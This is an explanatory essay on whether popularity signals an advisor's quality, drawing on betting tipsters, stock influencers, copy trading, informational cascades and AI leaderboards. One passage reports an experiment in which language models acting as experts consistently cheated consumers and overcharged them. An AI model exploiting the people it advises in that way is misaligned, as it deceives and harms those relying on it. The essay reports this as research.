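# Popularity as a Signal of Advisor Quality, from Tipsters to AI Leaderboards

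## What popularity can tell you about an advisor

People often choose whose advice to follow by how many others already follow it. A bettor joins the tipster with the most subscribers, a new investor copies an influencer with a large audience, and a company choosing an AI model may start with rankings from a public vote. Counting other people's choices is easier than checking an advisor's past advice, which takes time, data and sometimes expertise that the person seeking advice does not have. This shortcut works if good advisors attract larger followings than poor ones. Economists and philosophers have studied when that is likely, though mostly in other settings, such as juries and car repairs.

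### Terms

An *advisor* is any person or system whose statements others act on. A *popularity signal* is a count or rank based on other people's choices, such as followers, votes, stars or downloads. *Reliability* covers how often an advisor is right, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it reports its own failures. The match between confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence should turn out to be true.

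| Term | Betting | Investing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | A tipster who sells racing picks | An analyst or a stock influencer | A chatbot answering a question about a lease |
| Popularity signal | Subscribers to the tipster's channel | Followers of the influencer's account | A model's rank in an arena, where users vote between AI answers |
| Reliability | Profit or loss over every tip, losers included | Share of "buy" calls that beat the market | Share of answers that are correct, and whether the chatbot admits a failed task |
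| Calibration | Horses given a 30% chance win 30% of the time | Returns land inside an "80% likely" range 80% of the time | Answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time |

Two advisors can sound equally sure but differ a good deal in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several AI models a quiz on reading charts, with 102 scored answers per model, and recorded each model's stated confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same average confidence (97.9% and 97.8%), so a user who saw only that could not have told which was more accurate. GPT-5.6-sol got 97.1% of the answers right, and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 84.3%.

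Human forecasters can miss by much more. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from company executives over ten years. Each forecast gave a range that the executive thought 80% likely to contain the market's return. The return fell inside the range 36% of the time.

Researchers often combine accuracy and calibration in one number, the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On a question with four choices, someone who guesses at random and honestly reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. A model that is right 80% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.20, which is worse than the guesser's expected score.

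This happened in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 AI models on 200 private questions. Five of the models scored worse than the honest guesser, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. Accuracy and calibration went together more closely among the best models. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time, and its Brier score matched that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places.

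### Popularity as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the weight that a popularity signal deserves. Take 1,000 advisors, of whom 200 are good and 800 are poor. Suppose that 30% of the good ones are popular and 25% of the poor ones are. There are then 60 good popular advisors and 200 poor popular ones, so the chance that a popular advisor is good is:

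P(good | popular) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%

Picking at random from all 1,000 advisors would give a good one 20% of the time, and picking from the unpopular ones about 19% of the time. Popularity helps only slightly here, and more than three in four popular advisors are poor.

Now suppose that only 20% of the good advisors are popular, perhaps because they hedge their claims and are duller to read. There are then 40 good popular advisors and 200 poor ones, so the chance that a popular advisor is good falls to 17%. Someone choosing on popularity alone would do better to pick from the unpopular advisors. Researchers have found this pattern among stock influencers.

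The cause is easier to see in the odds form of the rule, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives as prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds. The prior odds of a good advisor are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the share of good advisors who are popular divided by the share of poor advisors who are popular. It is 30/25, or 1.2, in the first case and 20/25, or 0.8, in the second. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

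The formula does not include the size of the following. If the threshold for "popular" rises from ten thousand followers to a million, and 3% of good advisors and 2.5% of poor ones meet it, the ratio is still 1.2 and a popular advisor still has a 23% chance of being good. A larger following is better evidence only if it is relatively harder for poor advisors to get. For a popular advisor in this example to have an even chance of being good, the ratio would have to be 4, for instance with 30% of good advisors and 7.5% of poor ones being popular.

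The share of good advisors matters too. If 60% of advisors are good and the ratio is again 1.2, a popular advisor is good 64% of the time. People who choose popular advisors may then conclude that following the crowd serves them well, when nearly all of their success comes from the high share of good advisors.

Several signals together can be stronger evidence than one. If followers, star ratings and likes each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and each added separate information, the ratios would multiply to about 1.7 and the chance of a good advisor would rise from 20% to 30%. But the same people often supply all three, and counting one fan's opinion of a tipster three times overstates the evidence.

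### The case for crowds

There are good reasons to expect a ratio well above 1, at least in some settings. A famous example comes from an English livestock show, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) recounts that competitors paid sixpence to guess the dressed weight of an ox. According to Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), about 800 people entered, the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The middle guess was off by less than 1%, while the average individual error was far greater.

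The older, mathematical version dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If the votes are independent and each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

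Suppose 11 people have each tried two advisors and vote for the one they think is better. If each independently has a 70% chance of picking the better advisor, the majority is right about 92% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least six people are wrong. A large group can be reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter. With voters who are right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

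Following an advisor is not a formal vote, but Dietrich and List's definition of aggregation is broad enough to cover "voting with one's feet". So the theorem gives popularity its best defence, provided that three conditions hold:

- Voters judge independently.
- Voters can perceive quality, at least well enough to be right more often than wrong.
- Voters vote on the question that matters to the person relying on the result.

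Galton's crowd came close to meeting all three conditions. The competitors filled in separate cards, they knew farm animals, and a scale could show the correct answer.

Independence is the easiest condition to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If one of the 11 voters leads, and each of the other ten copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges alone with 70% accuracy, the majority is right about 73% of the time. That is down from 92% and only slightly better than a single voter. When the leader is right, the majority almost always is too, but when the leader is wrong, the independent votes rarely change the result.

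Secret voting does not fully solve this. Two bettors who never meet may read the same racing column, and if it is misleading they will tend to make the same mistake. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the accuracy of a very large crowd in that position levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it is neutral. If the column misleads its readers on 15% of races and helps on the rest, a crowd of a million readers will still back the wrong horse in about 15% of races. Dietrich and List call the original theorem's assumptions of independence and guaranteed competence unrealistic. They prove a weaker result, in which larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but only on issues where people tend to be competent, and they never become infallible.

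Voters also have to be answering the question that matters to the person relying on their vote. In the encyclopedia's example, voters in a presidential election may be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the correct answers can differ. The same problem arises with tipsters. A tipster who backs only strong favourites may pick winners 75% of the time, but if each winning bet of £4 earns £1, followers lose an average of 25p per bet (0.75 × £1 − 0.25 × £4). Followers may be right that this tipster picks the most winners, but a newcomer who wants to make money would still be wrong to rely on their vote.

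### Why advice is hard to judge

Whether voters can perceive quality depends on what they are buying. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished *search* qualities, which a buyer can inspect before purchase, from *experience* qualities, which the buyer discovers only through use. Nelson's examples in *Advertising as Information* are the style of a dress for search qualities and the taste of canned tuna for experience qualities. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence* qualities, which the buyer cannot judge well even after using the product. A *credence good* is a product or service whose important qualities are of this kind.

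Popularity should be fairly good evidence of a tuna brand's quality, because buyers who dislike a brand do not buy it again, so a poor brand has trouble staying large. Nelson argued that better brands tend to sell more and that firms therefore have reason to advertise a high rank. In three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972, Nelson found six brands that claimed to be the largest in their class and none that advertised a lower rank. Repeat purchase reduces the share of poor brands that become popular, which raises the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

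Repairs lack much of that correction. A garage's customer can tell whether the car runs but, as Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, not whether the work was necessary. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish three ways a seller can exploit this: doing too little, doing too much, and charging for work never done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was one third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the extra operations were unnecessary, but it fits the idea that informed patients are harder to overtreat.

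Economists disagree about how far competition can protect an uninformed buyer. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, honest service can survive if customers are alike, must in effect buy the treatment from the seller who makes the diagnosis, and can either verify the work or hold the seller liable for a failed repair. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers differ in how burdensome they find waiting and seeking a second opinion, and no equilibrium is free of fraud, even though a seller must fix the problem to be paid. Popularity would be weak evidence of honesty in such a market, because a customer whose problem was fixed may be satisfied despite being overcharged.

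Advice is often a credence good for similar reasons, and chance makes it even harder to judge. A tipster who gives a horse a 60% chance of winning may be right even if the horse loses. An investor who profits by following an analyst into a rising market cannot easily tell how much of the profit came from the analyst's judgment. Someone who settles a dispute on a chatbot's advice never learns what a court would have awarded. Some advice can be checked, however. A user can run computer code to see whether it works, and an outsider can judge a forecaster from a long, complete record, though not from a single forecast.

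Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the credence-goods framework to AI. When people use a language model as their main source of medical, legal or financial knowledge, it takes the place of an expert whose expertise they cannot evaluate well. Erlei tested this in an experimental market where each consumer had either a big or a small problem and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment fixed the small problem and an expensive one fixed both. No transaction succeeded when language models played both sides and no rule made the expert liable for an unsolved problem. The model experts set aggressive prices and consistently cheated, and the model consumers stayed away. Giving the experts an objective that included other people's welfare reduced the cheating, so the result depends heavily on the incentives in the game. Human consumers were also warier of AI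 experts when no liability rule protected them.

People with real legal problems seem to be less wary. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal advice, found that users relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and sounded reassuring. Many lacked the legal knowledge to check it. If such a user recommends the chatbot to a friend, the recommendation reflects how the advice read, and the user may never find out whether the advice was right.

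## How tipsters and stock influencers gain followers without skill

A tipster can build a good record by luck, and if enough people give tips, some of them will. Suppose 1,000 tipsters each give ten tips on even-odds bets by guessing. Each has a 56 in 1,024 chance of getting at least eight right, so on average about 55 of them will, and about one will get all ten right.

Bettors mostly see those 55. A tipster with eight winners can advertise that record, while one with three may stop posting or start again under a new name. The remaining records look better than they should because the failures have dropped out of view, an effect called *survivorship bias*. On their next ten tips the 55 will average five winners, like everyone else, but about three of them will get at least eight again and can then advertise 16 or more winners out of 20.

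A good short record is still some evidence of skill. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 tipsters can pick winners 55% of the time, which would be a valuable skill at even odds. About 10 of them will get at least eight tips right, and so will about 49 of the 900 guessers. Someone who picks one of these successful tipsters has a 17% chance of finding a skilled one, compared with 10% for a random pick.

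A lucky record can also be manufactured. Someone who opens ten channels and posts random tips on each has a 43% chance that at least one channel gets eight or more right, and can then delete the others. (AI developers can benefit from similar selection when they test several variants of a model and publish only the best scorer.)

An older fraud produces a winning record without relying on luck. The fraudster writes to 6,400 people before a match between two evenly matched teams, and tells half that one team will win and half that the other will. The fraudster then drops the 3,200 who received the wrong prediction and splits the rest in the same way for the next match. After six matches, 100 people have received six correct predictions in a row. If each pays £200 for the seventh, the fraudster makes £20,000. The victims saw every prediction before the match, and a guesser would get six in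 a row right only once in 64 tries on average. They do not know that 6,300 other people received at least one wrong prediction.

### How long a record must be

Telling a tipster who wins 55% of even-odds bets from one who wins 50% takes about 600 bets. This assumes a test that a guesser has a 5% chance of passing and a true 55% tipster has an 80% chance of passing. The usual approximation for the number of bets is:

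n ≈ ((1.645 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50))² ≈ 616

To pass, the tipster needs about 329 winners out of 616 tips, which takes almost four years at three tips a week. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values that give an unskilled tipster a 5% chance of passing and a skilled one an 80% chance.

A tipster with a smaller edge needs a longer record to demonstrate skill. About 150 bets are enough to detect a tipster who wins 60% of the time, but detecting one who wins 52% takes around 3,900. Bookmakers also take a margin. If a winning bet on either side of an even contest pays £10 profit for every £11 staked, a bettor must win 52.4% of the time to break even, and it takes about 2,200 bets to show that a 55% tipster beats that figure.

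Even a long record does not remove the effect of selection. If all 1,000 tipsters are guessing and each gives 616 tips, about 50 will still pass the test. But if 100 of them are right 55% of the time, about 80 skilled tipsters and 45 guessers will pass, so 64% of those who pass will be skilled. After ten tips, only 17% of the successful tipsters were skilled. The longer record therefore helps a great deal if it includes every tip.

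### How tipsters earn money

Newspaper tipsters publish their forecasts before the match, so outsiders can check all of them. Forrest and Simmons (2000), in *Forecasting Sport*, found that newspaper tips on English football did better than random picks, but that the tipsters did not make full use of public information. Beating random picks is a low bar for a bettor, because a bookmaker's odds already reflect much of what the public knows about the teams.

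Tipsters on social media may sell subscriptions, or give tips away and earn money from bookmakers as *affiliates*. An affiliate sends new customers to a bookmaker through a link, and the bookmaker pays either a fixed fee for each one or a share of what they later lose. With a fixed fee, the tipster earns more by bringing in more customers, whether or not the tips are any good. A share of losses is worse for followers, because the tipster earns money only if they lose. Under a 30% deal, a follower's £500 loss earns the tipster £150.

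Such deals also give tipsters a reason to recommend accumulators, which combine several bets and pay out only if all of them win. If a single bet loses 5% of the stake on average, an accumulator of four such bets loses about 19%. Winning accumulators also pay large sums, and screenshots of those wins are good advertising for the tipster.

### The StockTwits study

Individual records are often too short to separate skill from luck, but researchers can still estimate how common skill is in a large group. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) did this for StockTwits, a social network where investors post about stocks, using 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people from July 2013 to January 2017. The study includes people who post regardless of how many followers they have, so most of them were not influencers in the usual sense. The median was 10 followers, although the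 average was 1,037 and the most popular account had 489,704.

A Bloomberg algorithm had labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative about a stock. The researchers treated positive posts as tips to buy and negative ones as tips to sell, then measured the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, or about a month. To get the *abnormal return*, they subtracted the return expected from the stock's exposure to five common risk factors, such as the overall market and company size. If a stock had an abnormal return of −2% after a negative post, they credited the influencer with +2%. The influencer's measured *alpha* is the average of these results.

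Measured alpha is very noisy. The average was −0.67% a month, but the median standard error, which indicates how far luck could move one person's figure, was 2.86 percentage points. The researchers therefore treated each result as a sum:

measured alpha = true alpha + luck

A study of StockTwits influencers estimated the mix of three groups that best fitted everyone's measured results: skilled influencers, with a true alpha above zero; unskilled ones, with a true alpha of exactly zero; and "antiskilled" ones, with a true alpha below zero. It assumed that luck follows a normal distribution, which is wider for influencers with more erratic results. The method resembles estimating how many coins in a sack are biased after tossing each one ten times. Nobody could reliably pick out the biased coins, but an excess of lopsided results would show that the sack contains some. On StockTwits, 19.5%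 of influencers had results that would pass a 5% significance test, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone.

| Group | Share of influencers | Average monthly abnormal return | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% | Post less, and often go against recent price moves and popular opinion |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0% | Post more |
| Antiskilled | 55% | −2.3% | Post more, are more optimistic, and recommend stocks that have already risen |

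These shares come from the December 2024 full text and differ slightly in other versions. Kakhbod and colleagues reported 28%, 16% and 56% in March 2024, and 29%, 16% and 55% in their January 2025 slides.

Alphas vary widely within the skilled and antiskilled groups. About 5% of all influencers belong to a highly skilled subgroup with an average alpha of 8.1% a month, while the larger skilled subgroup averages 1.5%. Many antiskilled influencers do only slightly worse than the market, and the most common alpha in their group is about −0.3% a month. Only a true alpha of exactly zero counts as unskilled, so a small difference can separate "unskilled" from "antiskilled" influencers, and the classification depends on the model's assumptions.

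The model is also much more informative about the group than about any one person. Fewer than 3% of influencers were unambiguously skilled. Assigning each person to their most likely group lowered the skilled share to 20% and the unskilled share to 1%, leaving 79% antiskilled. So although the model finds a skilled minority, investors cannot reliably use it to identify the members.

StockTwits does not screen its contributors, which may partly explain the poor results. Kakhbod and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates that 56% of contributors to Seeking Alpha, which does screen them, and about 94% of professional analysts have skill. Those estimates use somewhat different methods, so the gaps are approximate.

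#### Who had more followers

Skilled influencers had fewer followers than the other two groups. The researchers used follower counts from February 2018, a year after the last posts in their data, to reduce the chance that popularity was affecting skill rather than the other way round.

The relationship was weak, however. In the March 2024 version, an influencer whose probability of being skilled was ten percentage points higher had about 8% fewer followers. That probability explained less than 1% of the variation in follower counts (on a logarithmic scale). An influencer's estimated monthly return had no detectable relationship with followers. In terms of Bayes' rule, being popular on StockTwits had a likelihood ratio somewhat below 1, so a large following was slight evidence against skill.

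Small investors nevertheless seemed to act on the bad advice. On the trading day after antiskilled influencers posted positively about a stock, small investors bought more of it relative to what they sold. Posts by skilled influencers had no significant effect.

#### Why followers chose them

The main explanation in the latest versions is engagement. Influencers who posted 1% more had about 0.7% more followers, but those who posted ten times as much were 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled. Optimistic posts also attracted slightly more followers, and optimistic influencers were less likely to be skilled. The Swiss Finance Institute, where one of the researchers holds a chair, says in *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026) that frequent, entertaining posts seemed to matter most for popularity.

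In one model of how influencers could gain followers without skill, followers value both good advice and visibility. Visibility depends on how many followers an influencer has and how much effort the influencer puts into engaging them. A larger audience makes that effort more rewarding, so influencers with more followers also engage more. As a result, doubling the number of followers quadruples visibility. Once an influencer with worse advice has a large enough lead, new followers keep choosing that account.

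The model does not show why bad influencers would get ahead. It assumes, without testing, that they start with more followers, gain more from each follower, or find engagement easier. In the simulation, a bad influencer earns 50% more per follower than a good one. Such an advantage seems plausible, since careful analysis takes time that could go into posting.

The March 2024 version emphasized another explanation more, that investors follow people who share their habits. An investor who likes to buy stocks that are already rising may prefer an influencer who does the same. Both explanations can be true, and in either case followers choose influencers for something other than their results.

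Popularity might also make advisors worse. Liangfei Qiu, who co-authored a study of traders on an anonymous social trading platform, says in ExpertFile's *Chasing followers makes crypto traders perform worse on social investment sites* that a large increase in followers made traders overconfident and more aggressive, and their later results suffered. When traders lost followers, they became even more aggressive. If the same happens on StockTwits, large followings could be partly responsible for the poor results associated with them, because the influencers in the StockTwits study had been gaining followers for years before February 2018.

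#### Betting against the bad influencers

In March 2024, Kakhbod and colleagues reported that betting against the stock influencers with the lowest expected alpha earned an abnormal return of 1.2% a month. They used posts from before 2016 to identify the bottom tenth of influencers, then tracked that group's later tips. The recommended stocks had an abnormal return of −1.24% over the next 20 trading days.

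Doing the opposite of everything they said would not have worked. The stocks they criticized also did poorly, with an abnormal return of −1.05%, so buying them would have underperformed the benchmark. The gain from betting against the stocks they recommended depends heavily on the adjustment for risk. Before any adjustment, those stocks rose by 2.2% over the 20 days. After adjusting for the overall market alone, their abnormal return was close to zero (−0.03%), and it became clearly negative only when the researchers added further factors such as company size. A real investor would also have had to pay to trade and to borrow the shares.

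Those unadjusted returns help explain how bad influencers keep their followers. Someone who bought those influencers' picks in 2016 would typically have made money, and few people compare their gains with a five-factor benchmark.

#### Whether skill lasts

Following the best influencers did not produce abnormal returns in the same test. The researchers selected the 10% of influencers with the highest expected alpha before 2016 and tracked the stocks they recommended afterwards. The abnormal return over 20 days was −0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers used the same data both to choose the best influencers and to measure their results, the return was +2.3%, but much of that was luck.

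The researchers found some lasting skill, but only after using their model to remove some of the luck from the results. An influencer's measured alpha before 2016 did not predict their measured alpha afterwards. With that adjustment, each extra percentage point of expected alpha in the earlier period went with 0.09 extra points in the later one, so an influencer who looked three points better than average could be expected to be about 0.3 points better later. That advantage is small, but it is more than an investor could have got from the follower count.

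The December 2024 version shows a stronger relationship, but it compares skill in the first year with skill over the whole period. The two are bound to match to some extent because the whole period includes the first year. Skilled influencers were also no more likely than others to stay active on the site, which is another reason not to expect bad advisors to disappear with time.

### Platforms where investors can see the trades

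Popularity seems to track performance better on a platform that shows investors' actual trades. In *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, Hull and Qi studied about 5.7 million trades by 32,000 users of a trading platform in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The platform rates each user from 0 to 3, mainly by Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to their volatility. Among influencers who joined at about the same time, those rated 3 had 26% more followers than those rated 0.

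The platform also keeps old trades on display after a user leaves. Wong (2025) points out in *The rise of finfluencers and social implications* that this prevents survivorship bias in the data. On StockTwits, investors would have had to work out an influencer's record from old posts. This difference in access to past records is one likely reason the two studies' findings conflict, although the studies also cover different countries and measure performance differently.

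Even on the Nordic platform, popularity depended on more than performance. Men had about 15% more followers than women with similar ratings and trading activity, and investors tended to follow people from their own country. The 100 most-followed users had an average rating of only 0.94, where 1 means a user has made a positive return and 2 means their Sharpe ratio is above the platform's median.

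Some followers had not chosen their influencers, because the platform automatically signed new users up to follow a rotating set of them. Hull and Qi used this near-random assignment to test whether influencers change what people do, and found that followers' trades moved closer to those of the people they followed, especially when selling. Influencers who disclosed ties to the company behind the platform traded more and held more of its investment products than other influencers did, which brought in fees for the company. These influencers' Sharpe ratios were no higher than those of the others.

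### Copy trading

Some platforms let users copy another investor's trades automatically, and copying is highly concentrated. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports that in May 2018, about 1% of ranked users on eToro, one of the largest of these platforms, had anyone copying them. The top 5% of those copied accounted for 93% of all copying relationships.

The same researchers ran an experiment with 176 people in Heidelberg to see how a ranking affects whom people choose to copy. Each participant chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it over 40 periods. The safest asset always paid 100. The riskiest started at 100. In each period it usually rose by 10% or fell by 3%, but it had a 4% chance of crashing to 50 and staying there. Someone who held it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash.

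Everyone then chose again, under one of three conditions:

- 80 participants made a second choice with no new information.
- 48 first saw a list of those 80 people's earlier choices, ranked by profit.
- 48 saw the same list and could also copy someone on it, without knowing what that person would choose next.

The ranking led people to take more risk. In the group that saw no ranking, 32% chose the riskiest asset the second time. Among those who saw the ranking but could not copy, 48% did. In the group that could copy, 65% either chose it themselves or copied someone who had chosen it earlier. Of the 17 people who copied, 12 picked the top earner and 15 picked someone who had held the riskiest asset. Such people tend to top a ranking by profit, because a risky asset produces both the largest gains and the largest losses. But 29% of those who could copy looked only at the top five places,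 where the losses did not appear.

People who had been more cautious in an earlier lottery task were more likely to copy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Copying may therefore lead cautious people to take more risk.

The participants who could copy earned the most on average. The top earner had unexpectedly switched to a less risky asset and done well, and 12 people had copied that choice. They were probably pleased with their decision, though they could not have predicted the switch from the ranking.

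Copied traders, like betting affiliates, are paid partly according to their following. Apesteguia and colleagues report that eToro offered popular investors fixed payments and up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them, while ZuluTrade, a currency-trading platform, paid a commission on copiers' trades. A commission on trading volume rewards frequent trades, whether or not they make money. A percentage of assets gives traders some reason to perform well, since copiers may leave after losses, but traders can also earn more by attracting new copiers. According to research summarised by Fordham's Gabelli School of Business, traders who posted, replied to followers and discussed their strategies were more likely to gain and keep followers, although financial performance remained critical.

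### Famous political experts

The best-known evidence on fame and accuracy comes from politics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They gave probabilities for events such as changes of government, and he compared these forecasts with what happened over the following years. Those in more demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

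Tetlock linked this to styles of thinking, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain events through one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, but hedgehogs are often better television guests because they give a clear answer and defend it. A fox might say that a government will probably survive and then list four ways it might not, and that answer is harder to fit into a short interview.

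## How copying and concern for reputation inflate a following

Luck or lively posting can give an advisor an early lead, and copying can turn that lead into a large following. Some people copy because they take other people's choices as evidence. Others copy to protect their reputations, since a bad choice is easier to defend if many people made it. In both cases, their choices don't add much new information about the advisor.

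### Informational cascades

The best-known model of copying is in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year. In both, a crowd can settle on the wrong choice even though everyone in it reasons correctly.

Suppose bettors decide one at a time whether to subscribe to a tipster, who is equally likely to be good or poor. Each bettor has a private impression of the tipster, perhaps from a few free tips, and that impression is right 70% of the time. Each also sees whether earlier bettors subscribed, but not their impressions.

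1. The first bettor has nothing else to go on and follows their own impression.
2. The second bettor can work out the first one's impression from the decision. Suppose the first subscribed. If the second also likes the tipster, they subscribe too. If not, the two impressions cancel out, the chance that the tipster is good returns to 50%, and the second bettor tosses a coin.
3. If both subscribed, the third bettor subscribes whatever their own impression. Even if it is unfavourable, the chance that the tipster is good is still 57%.
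4. The fourth bettor knows that the third would have subscribed in any case and so learns nothing from that decision. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who comes later.

From the third bettor onwards, this is an *informational cascade*, in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. If the first two bettors decline instead, everyone after them also declines, however good the tipster is. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third bettor is in the same position as the first.

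If the tipster is good, the first bettor subscribes with probability 0.7. The second then subscribes with probability 0.85 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). A correct cascade has therefore begun after two people with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. A wrong one has begun with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the next pair starts again, so a cascade almost always begins sooner or later. After ten people, the chance that none has begun is only 0.04%. In the long run:

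P(wrong cascade) = 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 25%

That figure stays the same however many people join, because everyone after the first pair to agree is copying. If 11 bettors with the same impressions had judged independently and voted, the majority would have been wrong only 8% of the time. In Bayes' rule, a cascade of subscribers has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (0.595/0.195), whatever its size.

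Copying still makes sense for each newcomer, who would be right 75% of the time by joining the cascade but only 70% of the time by judging alone. Later bettors are worse off, because they never learn what the newcomer privately thought.

Cascades go wrong more often when people judge less accurately. If each impression is right 90% of the time, only 6% of cascades are wrong, but the share rises to 43% if impressions are right 55% of the time, which may be closer to the truth for advice that is hard to check. If undecided bettors trust their own impression instead of tossing a coin, the share of wrong cascades in the 70% example falls from 25% to about 16%.

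A respected early follower can make the crowd wrong more often, even if that person knows slightly more than the others. Suppose everyone knows that the first bettor's impression is right 71% of the time and the others' 70%. A second bettor who disagrees will now defer to the first instead of tossing a coin, and so will everyone after that. The whole following then rests on one person's impression, which is wrong 29% of the time.

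Bikhchandani and colleagues also showed that if people can see each other's impressions as well as their decisions, a wrong choice does not last, because enough unfavourable impressions build up to change people's minds. A subscriber count shows only decisions, so a review that gives the results of 100 tips is more useful. It adds evidence even if the reviewer subscribed because everyone else had.

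Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a test of the tipster that is no more accurate than a single bettor's impression, and the result is bad. A bettor with an unfavourable impression now puts the chance that the tipster is good at 36% and declines to follow. Later bettors can again learn from the decisions of those before them, and the following may collapse.

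### Experiments with songs and comments

In real markets, researchers can rarely tell whether an option became popular because it was good or because it was already popular. In their 2006 paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this problem by running the same market several times. Their Music Lab experiment let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it.

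The researchers put some participants in an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads. The researchers measured quality by the independent group's choices, so "quality" here means what people like when they cannot see what others chose.

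In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions, and in the second they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and less predictable with the ranked list. Part of that difference may arise because people start at the top of a list, but leaderboards also combine popularity with position.

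Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single vote in a study published in 2013. They manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site over five months, MIT News reports. Each received an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote at random, so the three groups were equally good on average. Readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

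One artificial up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect. A few readers followed it, but more voted the comment up in response. The up-vote worked partly by changing opinions and partly by getting more people to vote, on a site where most votes were positive anyway. The effect varied by topic and by whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

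This asymmetry matters for advisors, because follower counts record only positive choices. Someone who distrusts a stock influencer cannot subtract a follower.

### When popularity corrects itself

An inferior option with a head start does not always keep its lead. According to the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), it can stay dominant only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

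Suppose that 15% of people would prefer the worse of two advisors without knowing what others chose, but that by accident 95% of the first group chose that advisor. If newcomers give equal weight to their own preferences and the crowd's choices, 55% of them still choose the worse advisor. If this second group is as large as the first, the worse advisor's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the next group choose that advisor. The share keeps falling until the better advisor has more followers.

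Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments in which the crowd initially favoured an inferior option, and found that the better option was gaining ground in all six. In a sequel to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the songs' apparent popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that most songs experienced a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which false popularity became real. But van de Rijt found that participants had corrected much of the mismatch between quality and popularity by the time the experiment stopped, and were still correcting it.

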